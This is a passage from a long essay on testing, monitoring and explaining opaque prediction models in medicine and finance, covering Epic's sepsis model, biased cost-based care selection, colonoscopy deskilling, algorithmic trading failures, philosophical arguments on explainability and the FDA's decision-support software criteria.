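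*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of Epic's sepsis model as a form of logistic regression, a kind of model that people can often interpret. But this one was opaque, largely because Epic kept it proprietary, so outsiders had to judge it by its results.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, counting a score of 6 or more as an alert. The AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

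| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and its specificity was 83%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so the share of flagged patients who had it was:

(0.066 × 0.33) / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) = 12%

The other 88% were false alarms. Many of the correct alerts added little because doctors had already given the patient antibiotics in time. Only 183 of the 843 correctly flagged patients had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

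No single clinician could have worked this out at the bedside. A doctor with 100 such patients would have six or seven with sepsis. The model would flag about two of them, along with 16 patients without sepsis. Those false alarms would not look suspicious, since most alerts for an uncommon condition are false even when the model is good. The missed cases would be even harder to notice, because they produce no alert and a doctor who recognises sepsis unaided has no reason to look up the score.

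Keeping a tally would not help much either, because a model that caught 60% of cases would still catch two or fewer out of seven about 10% of the time. But a hospital can pool its records. It needs about 340 sepsis cases to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, and the Michigan hospital had that many roughly every six weeks.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained why Epic's figures differed from the Michigan team's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after doctors had acted.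 Singh criticised Epic for using a definition that mattered less to patients, not for miscalculating.

The first version of the sepsis model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion of sepsis could raise the score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes a later test on 77,000 adults. In that test, the model looked accurate largely because of predictions it made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

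Epic replied that the researchers had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more than the 67% of cases already missed and left the AUC unchanged. The same article mentions a study of 11,500 patients that associated the system with a 4% reduction in deaths among people with sepsis. A poor predictor could conceivably save lives by making staff check patients more often, but an association can't establish that this system did.

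The model's performance varied between hospitals, and Michigan's result did not hold everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is good. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in one network, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A hospital could therefore learn little from one good result elsewhere about how well the model would work for its own patients.

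A model's performance can also change over time at a single hospital, which engineers call drift. When Covid-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped across 24 hospitals even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients (Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that Michigan's hospital had switched its sepsis alerts off in April 2020 for this reason. Staff can notice a sudden rise in alerts, but they had no comparable signal that the model had already been missing most cases.

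### What changed in the second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are harder to interpret than logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. They compared the health systems at whatever score would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

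| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before doctors acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

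The new version beat the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did nearly as well when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis, so it depends much less on doctors' orders than the old one did.

Most alerts are still false. At Michigan, the specificity was the same 83% as in the 2021 test and the sensitivity was nearly twice as high, yet 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. Sepsis was rarer in the new sample, which included emergency visits and used a different definition of sepsis. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. The last row of the table shows a more serious limitation. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in the first hour, and some patients already have sepsis by then.

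Nobody has yet shown that the new version reduces deaths, and the study was not designed to measure whether it does. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### A programme that predicted spending instead of illness

The sepsis model predicted its target poorly. A model that predicts its target well can still do harm if the target is wrong. American health systems used one such model to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, such as nursing support. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that the model used future medical costs as a stand-in for future illness.

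Sicker patients usually cost more to treat, but less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes and heart disease, but one receives $10,000 of treatment a year and the other, who can't easily get to a clinic, receives $7,000. A model that uses predicted cost to measure need will rank the second person as less in need of help, even if it predicts both bills perfectly.

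The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. A hospital that checked the predictions against later bills would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could compare the model's scores for patients at a large hospital with those patients' blood tests, blood pressure and diagnoses. At the score cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

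Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. After they told the manufacturer, it confirmed the result on its own national data and worked with them on a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84%. Fixing the target required someone to ask what the score measured and to have health records to check it against, but it did not require understanding the model's internal workings.

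### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Software can work as intended and still affect how well doctors perform without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without the software depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done without the software in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

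| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Doctors' unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive when it is off.

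The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so other changes that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas in ways that age and sex do not capture, or busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers had no record of how long each examination took, so they couldn't check whether doctors had hurried.

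The last column of the table also makes the result harder to interpret, because detection with the software was lower than detection before it was introduced. That should not have happened if the only change was that doctors had become worse without help. The difference could be due to chance, a change in the patients, or doctors becoming less careful even with the software on. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which can happen when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

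If the effect is real, part of the software's apparent benefit in the colonoscopy trials could come from doctors doing worse without it, since doctors in such trials often switch between working with and without software.

A Norwegian trial has since found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

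| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software. After they stopped using it, their detection rate, adjusted for differences between patients, was about the same as at the start. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

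The Norwegian trial did not exactly replicate the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

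A third study followed 53 doctors over three years. Those who started with high detection rates kept improving without software, and the others showed no significant change, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). However, improvement from three years of ordinary practice could mask some harm caused by the software. Sánchez calls the Polish finding a "signal", a result that needs testing before anyone relies on it, and that still seems right. In a US survey reported in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

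### Four failures in automated investing and trading

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions with a computer model that weighed the expected return of each share against its risk. In a February 2011 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described an error that had entered the model's code in 2007. One part of the program sent some risk figures as percentages and others as decimals, and another part failed to convert them. A 5% risk sent as 0.05 instead of 5 would count as a hundredth of its real size. The model therefore gave too little weight to some of the main risks.

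An employee found the error in June 2009. A senior official told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately, and the firm kept blaming its poor results on other causes. Clients learned of the error only in April 2010, after SEC examiners had begun asking questions. It had affected 608 portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm repaid that amount and paid a $25 million penalty. The clients could hardly have found the error themselves, because they had no access to the code and the losses averaged about $360,000 per portfolio, spread over years that included the 2008 financial crisis.

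On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a firm that executed share orders for brokers, started using new software on its servers. According to the SEC's October 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy the software to one of the eight servers. The new software reused an old switch, which on that server turned on a trading function Knight had stopped using years earlier. The old function could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

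Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not set them up as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, which involved many firms, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then mostly recovered. In a joint report that September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall partly to a fund that was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows the market. The fund used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

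Fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth that afternoon, so volume was high without the many buyers that usually accompany it. If such resales raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 30,000, the program would raise its own sales from 900 a minute to 2,700, even with no new buyers. Economists still disagree about how much this program mattered, and a British trader later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders that day. Regulators could reconstruct the events only because they could collect records from many firms, and it took them almost five months.

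The most recent case involved control over the models themselves. According to the SEC's January 2025 order against Two Sigma, a large quantitative investment firm, employees recognised by March 2019 that too many staff could change the settings of models used to trade clients' money. The firm did not properly fix this until August 2023, and in the meantime one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Some funds earned much more than they otherwise would have, and others lost a total of $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. It also paid $90 million in penalties.

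| Case | Cause | Role of learned models |
|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | A mistake in ordinary code, then concealment | The model used statistics, but the fault was in the code |
| Flash crash | A fixed selling rule in a nervous market | None in the regulators' account of the selling program |
| Knight Capital | Old code on one server | None |
| Two Sigma | Weak control over who could change models | The models may have learned from data, but the fault was in the controls |

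These cases don't show that learned models are safer. Investigators can point to a wrong line of code or an unauthorised change, but when a learned model stops predicting well, its poor returns look like bad luck, and regulators may never hear about the model.

### What monitoring requires

Many hospitals do not check the models they use. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that 65% of US hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. These figures probably overstate continuing monitoring, because a hospital could answer yes after a single test before launch. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues was the first outside test of the second version of Epic's model at several health systems, and it came more than three years after that version's release. In finance,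 supervisors expect banks to keep checking their models, but outsiders seldom see the results.

Monitoring depends above all on good outcome data, which are hard to collect. For the sepsis model, a hospital needs to know when each patient became ill, not just whether someone later billed for sepsis. Using the model can also distort the data. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so appear correct, while a patient with sepsis whom nobody treats is never counted as a missed case. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that these effects did not seriously distort their results.

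A hospital also needs to record which version, threshold and local adjustments produced each score. A patient with a score of 20 would set off an alert at Michigan's 60% setting but not at Emory's. Ferrario and Hatherley note that two copies of apparently the same system can come to behave differently at different sites. They propose tracking every change but telling users only about those that pass a set limit, such as a rise in missed cases among older patients. A record of what was running on each server would also have helped Knight's engineers, who increased the firm's losses by removing the wrong code.

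Outsiders need access because the people who know of a fault may have reasons to keep quiet, as at AXA Rosenberg. The public learned of some of Watson for Oncology's faults only when journalists obtained internal slides. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's model without Epic's help because they had the scores and the patients' records. Singh called for more regulatory oversight and for open-source models that anyone can test and hospitals can switch off if they prove useless.

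Hospitals can also record how often staff override a system or disagree with it. These rates are available within days, long before most outcomes, and a sudden change may be the earliest sign of drift. But a high override rate does not show that staff are using good judgement. With the first sepsis model, a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time but would have ignored all 843 patients the model had correctly flagged. A very low rate could mean that the system is accurate or that nobody is checking it. To find out which, a hospital can follow up a random sample of cases where staff agreed with the system, as well as cases where they did not. It can also occasionally have staff work without the system to see how well they still do.

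## Whether an accurate system must also be understood

A hospital can test a system and find it accurate without knowing how it reaches its answers. Philosophers disagree about whether that is good enough for treating patients. An invented case helps in judging their arguments. A woman with advanced cancer can choose between two treatments, and an opaque system that has proved accurate in trials predicts how she would fare on each.

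| | Stronger treatment | Gentler treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival | 18 months | 15 months |
| Months with severe side effects | 8 | 1 |
| Months without them | 10 | 14 |

The system ranks treatments by expected survival, so it puts the stronger treatment first. But the patient would rather give up three months of life and avoid most of the side effects.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

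In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that proven accuracy can be enough. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is reasonable to insist on explanations only where people understand the causes well, as engineers do when they design a bridge.
2. Medicine often lacks such knowledge. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies patients' moods.
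3. Where theory is weak, careful testing is a better guide than explanation.
4. Choosing a less accurate system can leave patients with missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
5. Doctors may therefore use an opaque system that has proved more accurate than the alternatives at a particular task.

History gives some support for trusting tests over theories. Surgeons used to remove far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they believed this would stop the disease returning, until a series of trials proved them wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why they should work. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

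These examples show that a wrong explanation can be dangerous, but they do not show that a correct one has no value. London's conclusion also applies only to the task tested. The trials tested whether the system predicts survival, so the patient has good reason to believe the figures of 18 and 15 months. Nobody tested whether it picks the treatment she would want, so London's argument gives her no reason to follow its ranking.

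Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a more accurate system does not always make patients healthier, because doctors may ignore it. Experts are especially likely to reject advice from a system they find opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right 80% of the time, an opaque system 92% and a readable one 88%. If doctors follow the opaque system in 60% of cases and the readable one in 95%, and otherwise decide for themselves, the results are:

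Opaque: 0.60 × 92 + 0.40 × 80 = 87.2%

Readable: 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 80 = 87.6%

The less accurate system comes out slightly ahead, but only because of the invented figures for how often doctors follow each one, and real doctors may behave differently. Most of the British clinicians interviewed about ECG software did not mind opacity if the software was accurate enough. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to favour explanations over accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

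### Reliability as a reason for belief

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a conclusion similar to London's from a theory of knowledge. They hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, even if the believer cannot follow the process. They call this view computational reliabilism. A good record is not enough on its own, since it could be luck, so their definition compares two probabilities:

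P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy, given that earlier success was luck)

Durán and Jongsma would tell a reliable process from a lucky one by checking its results against known answers and experimental data, testing whether those results depend on some quirk of the model, reviewing its history of use, and asking experts to judge it. None of these checks requires seeing inside the system. *Beyond transparency* (2025) presents the same view as a form of externalism, the position that a belief can be justified by facts the believer has no access to.

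Durán and Jongsma also argue that using a program to explain an opaque model doesn't remove the opacity, because the explaining program is usually opaque too. This is a good argument against relying on heat maps, but it doesn't apply to a scorecard that people can read directly. *The Allure of Simplicity* compares explanations, reliabilism and models designed to be readable, and favours the last.

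A system's reliability can be hard to state. Durán and Jongsma say that Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen, but the Copenhagen test measured agreement with local doctors, not reliability. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a deeper difficulty with believing whichever is more reliable when a doctor and a system disagree. Which one is more reliable may depend on which cases one counts. Suppose the patient is 83 and has an uncommon type of tumour. The system might be more accurate than her oncologist for cancer patients in general and for that tumour, but less accurate for people over 80. There may be too few 83-year-olds with the tumour to compare the system with the oncologist on patients like her.

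Reasons can help settle such a disagreement. If the oncologist says the patient's kidneys could not tolerate the full dose, someone can check whether the system had the patient's kidney results. This check requires a record of the system's inputs, which is much easier to get than an account of its inner workings.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief is enough to justify a treatment. In one of their examples, an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, and both could say they were putting safety first. Similarly, the cancer patient's doctor can be justified in believing the 18-month forecast and still be wrong to give her the stronger treatment.

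### False reassurance from explanations

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations for individual patients may do more harm than good. Current methods only approximate what a model does, and a doctor still has to decide whether the area or factor an explanation points to makes sense. People tend to read a plausible explanation as confirmation, so it can make them more confident even when the output is wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that doctors should rely on thorough validation in many different populations, and that explanations are more useful to developers looking for faults. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reported that Babic and colleagues made a similar case that year and called the result "ersatz understanding".

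The cancer patient could easily be misled in this way. A list of factors might show that her age, tumour stage and blood counts produced the forecast of 18 months. She might find the list convincing, but she would not learn from it that the ranking leaves out side effects. One sentence explaining that the system ranks treatments by survival would help her more, and anyone who knew the ranking's design could write it.

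Validation can also give false reassurance. Epic reported good results for its first sepsis model but had tested it against a poor definition of sepsis. Some explanations have proved useful since 2021, such as the written reasoning that helped a checking program catch most of the answers in which one language model had been misled. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, published in February 2026, argues that critics are too dismissive of such explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues were writing about the methods of their time, so better methods could weaken their case, but validation would still be needed.

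### The reasons a doctor owes a patient

Another objection is that doctors owe their patients reasons as well as accuracy, because patients have the right to decide about their own treatment and need reasons to do so. A doctor who does not know why a system recommends a treatment cannot explain the recommendation to the patient, and so should not simply act on it. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) bases a similar view on the fiduciary relationship between doctor and patient, in which the patient is vulnerable and depends on the doctor to act in her interest. It holds that explanations must suit the needs of patients as well as doctors.

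This argument assumes that the patient needs the system's reasons. The woman in the example needs to know how long she is likely to live on each treatment, how ill she would feel, and how often such forecasts are right. Her doctor can tell her all this without knowing anything about the system's weights. Durán and Jongsma likewise say that doctors must be able to explain what the treatments would involve, but need not explain the algorithm.

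Some decisions call for more than accuracy. When doctors want to stop a treatment they consider futile, families often want to know whether it would really fail or whether the hospital is saving its resources for others. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that opaque systems may suit such disputes poorly, but that greater accuracy might make up for this. Even consistently accurate forecasts could mislead here. If a hospital used to withdraw treatment early from a certain group of patients, a model trained on its records would predict that such patients die soon, and the forecast would not show that the withdrawals had caused some of the deaths.

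*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and that relying on such systems could leave patients with less trust in their care. *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains this distinction using accounts in which trusting someone means believing that they take your interests to heart. A good oncologist would change a recommendation on learning how much a patient dreads the side effects, partly because the patient is counting on the oncologist to care. This is a strong argument for keeping a doctor involved, but not for making the software understandable, since a scorecard that anyone can read doesn't care about the patient either.

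### Patients unlike those in the trials

Testing is also weak evidence about rare patients. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has both this cancer and a certain liver disease. A trial of 10,000 patients would include about ten of them. Even if the system got all ten right, its true error rate for such patients could be as high as 26%, because at that rate it would still have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes:

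0.74¹⁰ = 0.049

Someone who knows how a drug works can sometimes foresee a danger without a trial. For example, if the liver normally breaks the drug down, a doctor can predict that a diseased liver may let it build up to a dangerous level. Nobody can reason this way about a model whose workings are unknown. This seems to be the best argument for understanding a system as well as testing it.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that medical AI works reliably only on common kinds of cases. They cite programs for reading X-rays that raised far too many false alarms on children's wrists, which contain growth plates that adults lack. But a radiologist might have predicted that failure without looking inside the program, because a growth plate appears as a gap in the bone that can look like a fracture. Toma and Yusupov also suggest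 adding a second program that warns doctors when a patient differs greatly from those in the training data.

Knowledge of the disease and the data can therefore replace some knowledge of the model. London applied this idea to the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The prediction was correct given the intensive care that such patients normally received. Using it to decide who could go home would have been a mistake, because the records did not show how these patients would do without that care. London recommends using each system only for the task on which people have tested it. That is sensible, but the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the asthma rule in another model.

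### Values hidden in a ranking

Rosalind McDougall, also writing in 2019, used Watson for Oncology to argue that AI could impose values on patients. The best treatment depends partly on what a patient cares about, but Watson, as McDougall described it, ranked treatments by how well they prolonged life, a goal the patient had not chosen. Nothing in the program prompted doctors or patients to notice that the ranking depended on a value. McDougall feared that computers would decide what was best for patients, as doctors once had.

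This objection fits the woman in the example exactly. Let *w* be the value she puts on a month with severe side effects, as a fraction of a month without them. The two treatments are then worth:

Stronger: 10 + 8w

Gentler: 14 + w

The two treatments are equally good when 7w = 4, or w is about 0.57. Someone who values a bad month at more than 57% of a good one should choose the stronger treatment, but this patient evidently values it at less. A system that ranks treatments by survival counts a bad month as equal to a good one (w = 1) for every patient.

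Durán and Jongsma reply that the problem is giving patients too little choice, not opacity. They are right that even a transparent ranking by survival would favour the same treatment. But opacity can make the problem harder to correct. STAT had found that Watson's ratings came from a few New York doctors, who may have given weight to side effects, perhaps differently for each cancer. A patient can't adjust for unrecorded weights as she could for a ranking that she knew ignored side effects.

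McDougall argued that the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start, so it was not enough for doctor and patient to discuss the list afterwards. McDougall proposed software that can adapt to each patient's goals. In this example, the system would have to predict side effects as well as survival and let the patient set *w* herself. The predictive model could remain opaque. Setting *w* would not capture some concerns, such as a patient's wish above all to be well for a daughter's wedding in June. *Lost in digitalization*, published in November 2026, argues more generally that turning patients into data disregards their lived experience.

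### Whether human experts are any less opaque

Defenders of opaque systems often point out that doctors are opaque too. Hatherley and colleagues quote Zerilli and others, who observed that people are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. If patients accept advice from experts who cannot report how they reached it, demanding more of software looks like a double standard.

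The claim about people is largely right. An oncologist may recommend the stronger treatment because of one memorable patient and sincerely give a different reason. But patients have other grounds for accepting a doctor's advice, including being able to question it. They might ask whether the advice would be the same for someone who feared nausea more than an earlier death. Even if the oncologist's original explanation was false, the question brings the patient's wishes into the decision and may change it. A fixed ranking cannot respond to such questions. Modern language models can, so this difference between people and machines is less clear than it was in 2019, although a model's answer may leave out what influenced it.

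Medical licensing gives less support to those who demand explanations. Examiners cannot look inside a doctor's head, so they test candidates and require years of supervised practice, which is close to what Durán and Jongsma propose for software. But a medical licence covers a wide range of work, and a doctor who treats common cancers well will usually recognise a case that needs another specialist. A program that does well on one task may give no sign that it has been given a different one.

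Doctors also have much in common with their patients. An oncologist knows without being told that eight months of vomiting is bad. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a metal marker at the edge of the film, but a neural network might. People can roughly predict one another's mistakes, which helps them decide when to get a second opinion. But a shared background can also hide mistakes, for instance if every doctor in a hospital assumes that longer survival is better.

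Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that professionals could work with opaque systems as handlers work with dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but knows from training and experience when to rely on it, and remains responsible for what happens. Wood and Rebera similarly think that people with good judgement and some basic knowledge of a system can use it responsibly. Such experience is less useful when a system keeps changing, and AI systems can change more suddenly than dogs usually do. Ferrario and Hatherley warn that an update can make what users have learned about a system out of date without their noticing.

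### From drugs to markets

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) takes the comparison with drugs further than London did. It argues that a drug's mechanism can be too complex for anyone to follow fully, so methods for testing drugs can guide the testing of software. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* calls the comparison misguided. It points out that only specialists may operate radiography machines, because someone has to control how they can fail. That is a good argument for training users, but operators mostly need to know when the machine fails and only sometimes need to know why it does.

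A more serious difference is that a drug's measured effect often carries over from one hospital to another. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that a model may do much worse even at another hospital in the same city. A pill contains the same molecule everywhere, but a model's inputs depend on local scanners, patients and record-keeping. Hospitals can largely deal with this by retesting the model at each site.

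Repeated testing helps investors much less, because using a trading method can destroy what made it work. Lithium does not get weaker when more patients take it. Suppose, though, that a trading strategy beats the market by 4% a year when almost nobody uses it, and that this lead shrinks by one percentage point for every $1 billion invested in it:

Extra return (%) = 4 − billions of dollars invested

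A trial with $10 million would correctly find an extra return of 3.99%. The extra return would fall to 2% with $2 billion invested and to zero with $4 billion. London's argument depends on the tested effect lasting once people use the system, but here using the system removes the effect.

Investors also find it harder to apply Durán and Jongsma's distinction between reliability and luck. If 1,000 worthless strategies each have an even chance of beating the market in any year, about 31 will do so five years in a row. A hospital can rule out most such luck by assigning thousands of patients to groups at random, but an investor cannot rerun the five years to test a strategy again.

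Lending falls between medicine and trading. Applicants who learn what a lender looks for may change their behaviour, but they can't easily fake years of repayments, so a tested credit model will probably stay useful for longer than a trading signal.

Antibiotics are a closer parallel to trading strategies than lithium is, because they too become less effective as more people use them, in their case because bacteria develop resistance. But a doctor can have a patient's sample tested in a laboratory to check that an antibiotic still works before giving it. Investors have no comparable test unless they know what their strategy exploits.

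## Responsibility for AI-assisted decisions in medicine

In the United States, whether regulators review a program depends partly on whether a doctor can check the basis for its advice. If the advice harms a patient, negligence and product liability law determines who pays, but courts have so far applied that law to AI in very few cases.

### The American test for decision-support software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software. In December 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support programs from the definition of a device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. A program is exempt only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

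1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables those professionals to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

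A program that fails any of these criteria is a device, and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale. Opacity can therefore bring medical software under rules that a more transparent program would avoid, though it doesn't make the software illegal. The fourth criterion matters mainly for software that works from written records and ordinary test results. A program that analyzes mammograms, such as Transpara, is a device no matter how well radiologists understand it.

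Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the current version, gives the FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth criterion. Developers should tell doctors which patients the program is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and what data they relied on. For each patient, the program should show relevant facts and any missing or unexpected values. The FDA recommends this however complex the software is, and even if the algorithm is secret. The guidance isn't binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

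The FDA can class a program as a medical device even if it has a good test record. It gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written report and the patient's records. The developers trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance. The FDA still classes it as a device because doctors cannot tell which information it takes from the records, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

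US law on medical AI resembles a compromise between philosophers who want proof that a program is accurate and those who want reasons for its advice. If doctors can check the advice, the law relies on their judgement. If they can't, the FDA can demand evidence that the program is safe and effective.

The FDA also considers that doctors making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice, so software for such decisions fails the fourth criterion. The FDA's examples include a program that analyses patient records and warns staff of sepsis, as Epic's does.

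The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance with the current version on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, describes the changes as modest. In 2022 the FDA expected exempt programs to offer a list of options. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against a program that offers only one, if only one is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. It does not say how developers should judge whether only one option is appropriate. The FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth, with little practical effect, and put more emphasis on not overloading doctors with information.

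### Watson for Oncology and a language model under the test

IBM sold Watson for Oncology before this guidance existed, but the program shows how the test works. The table compares Watson with a language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests diagnoses.

| Criterion | Watson for Oncology | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Probably met | Met for written notes, but not for scans or ECG traces |
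| Medical information | Probably met | Met if it uses records and well-accepted sources |
| Advice to professionals | Met, since it gave doctors a ranked list | Met if doctors use it, but not if patients do |
| Basis open to review | Probably not met | Doubtful |

One of the FDA's examples of exempt software ranks approved cancer drugs using outcomes reported in clinical studies, much like what many people thought Watson did. To qualify for the exemption, the software must show doctors the full studies, explain the ranking, and identify the studies that best match the patient. Watson also displayed studies, but it did not derive its rankings from them.

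IBM might have met the fourth criterion by being more open, because the FDA accepts an expert panel's opinion as a basis for advice. IBM would have had to tell doctors that one or two New York specialists had ranked the treatments for each cancer using made-up patients, explain the rankings, and report how well the program had performed in tests.

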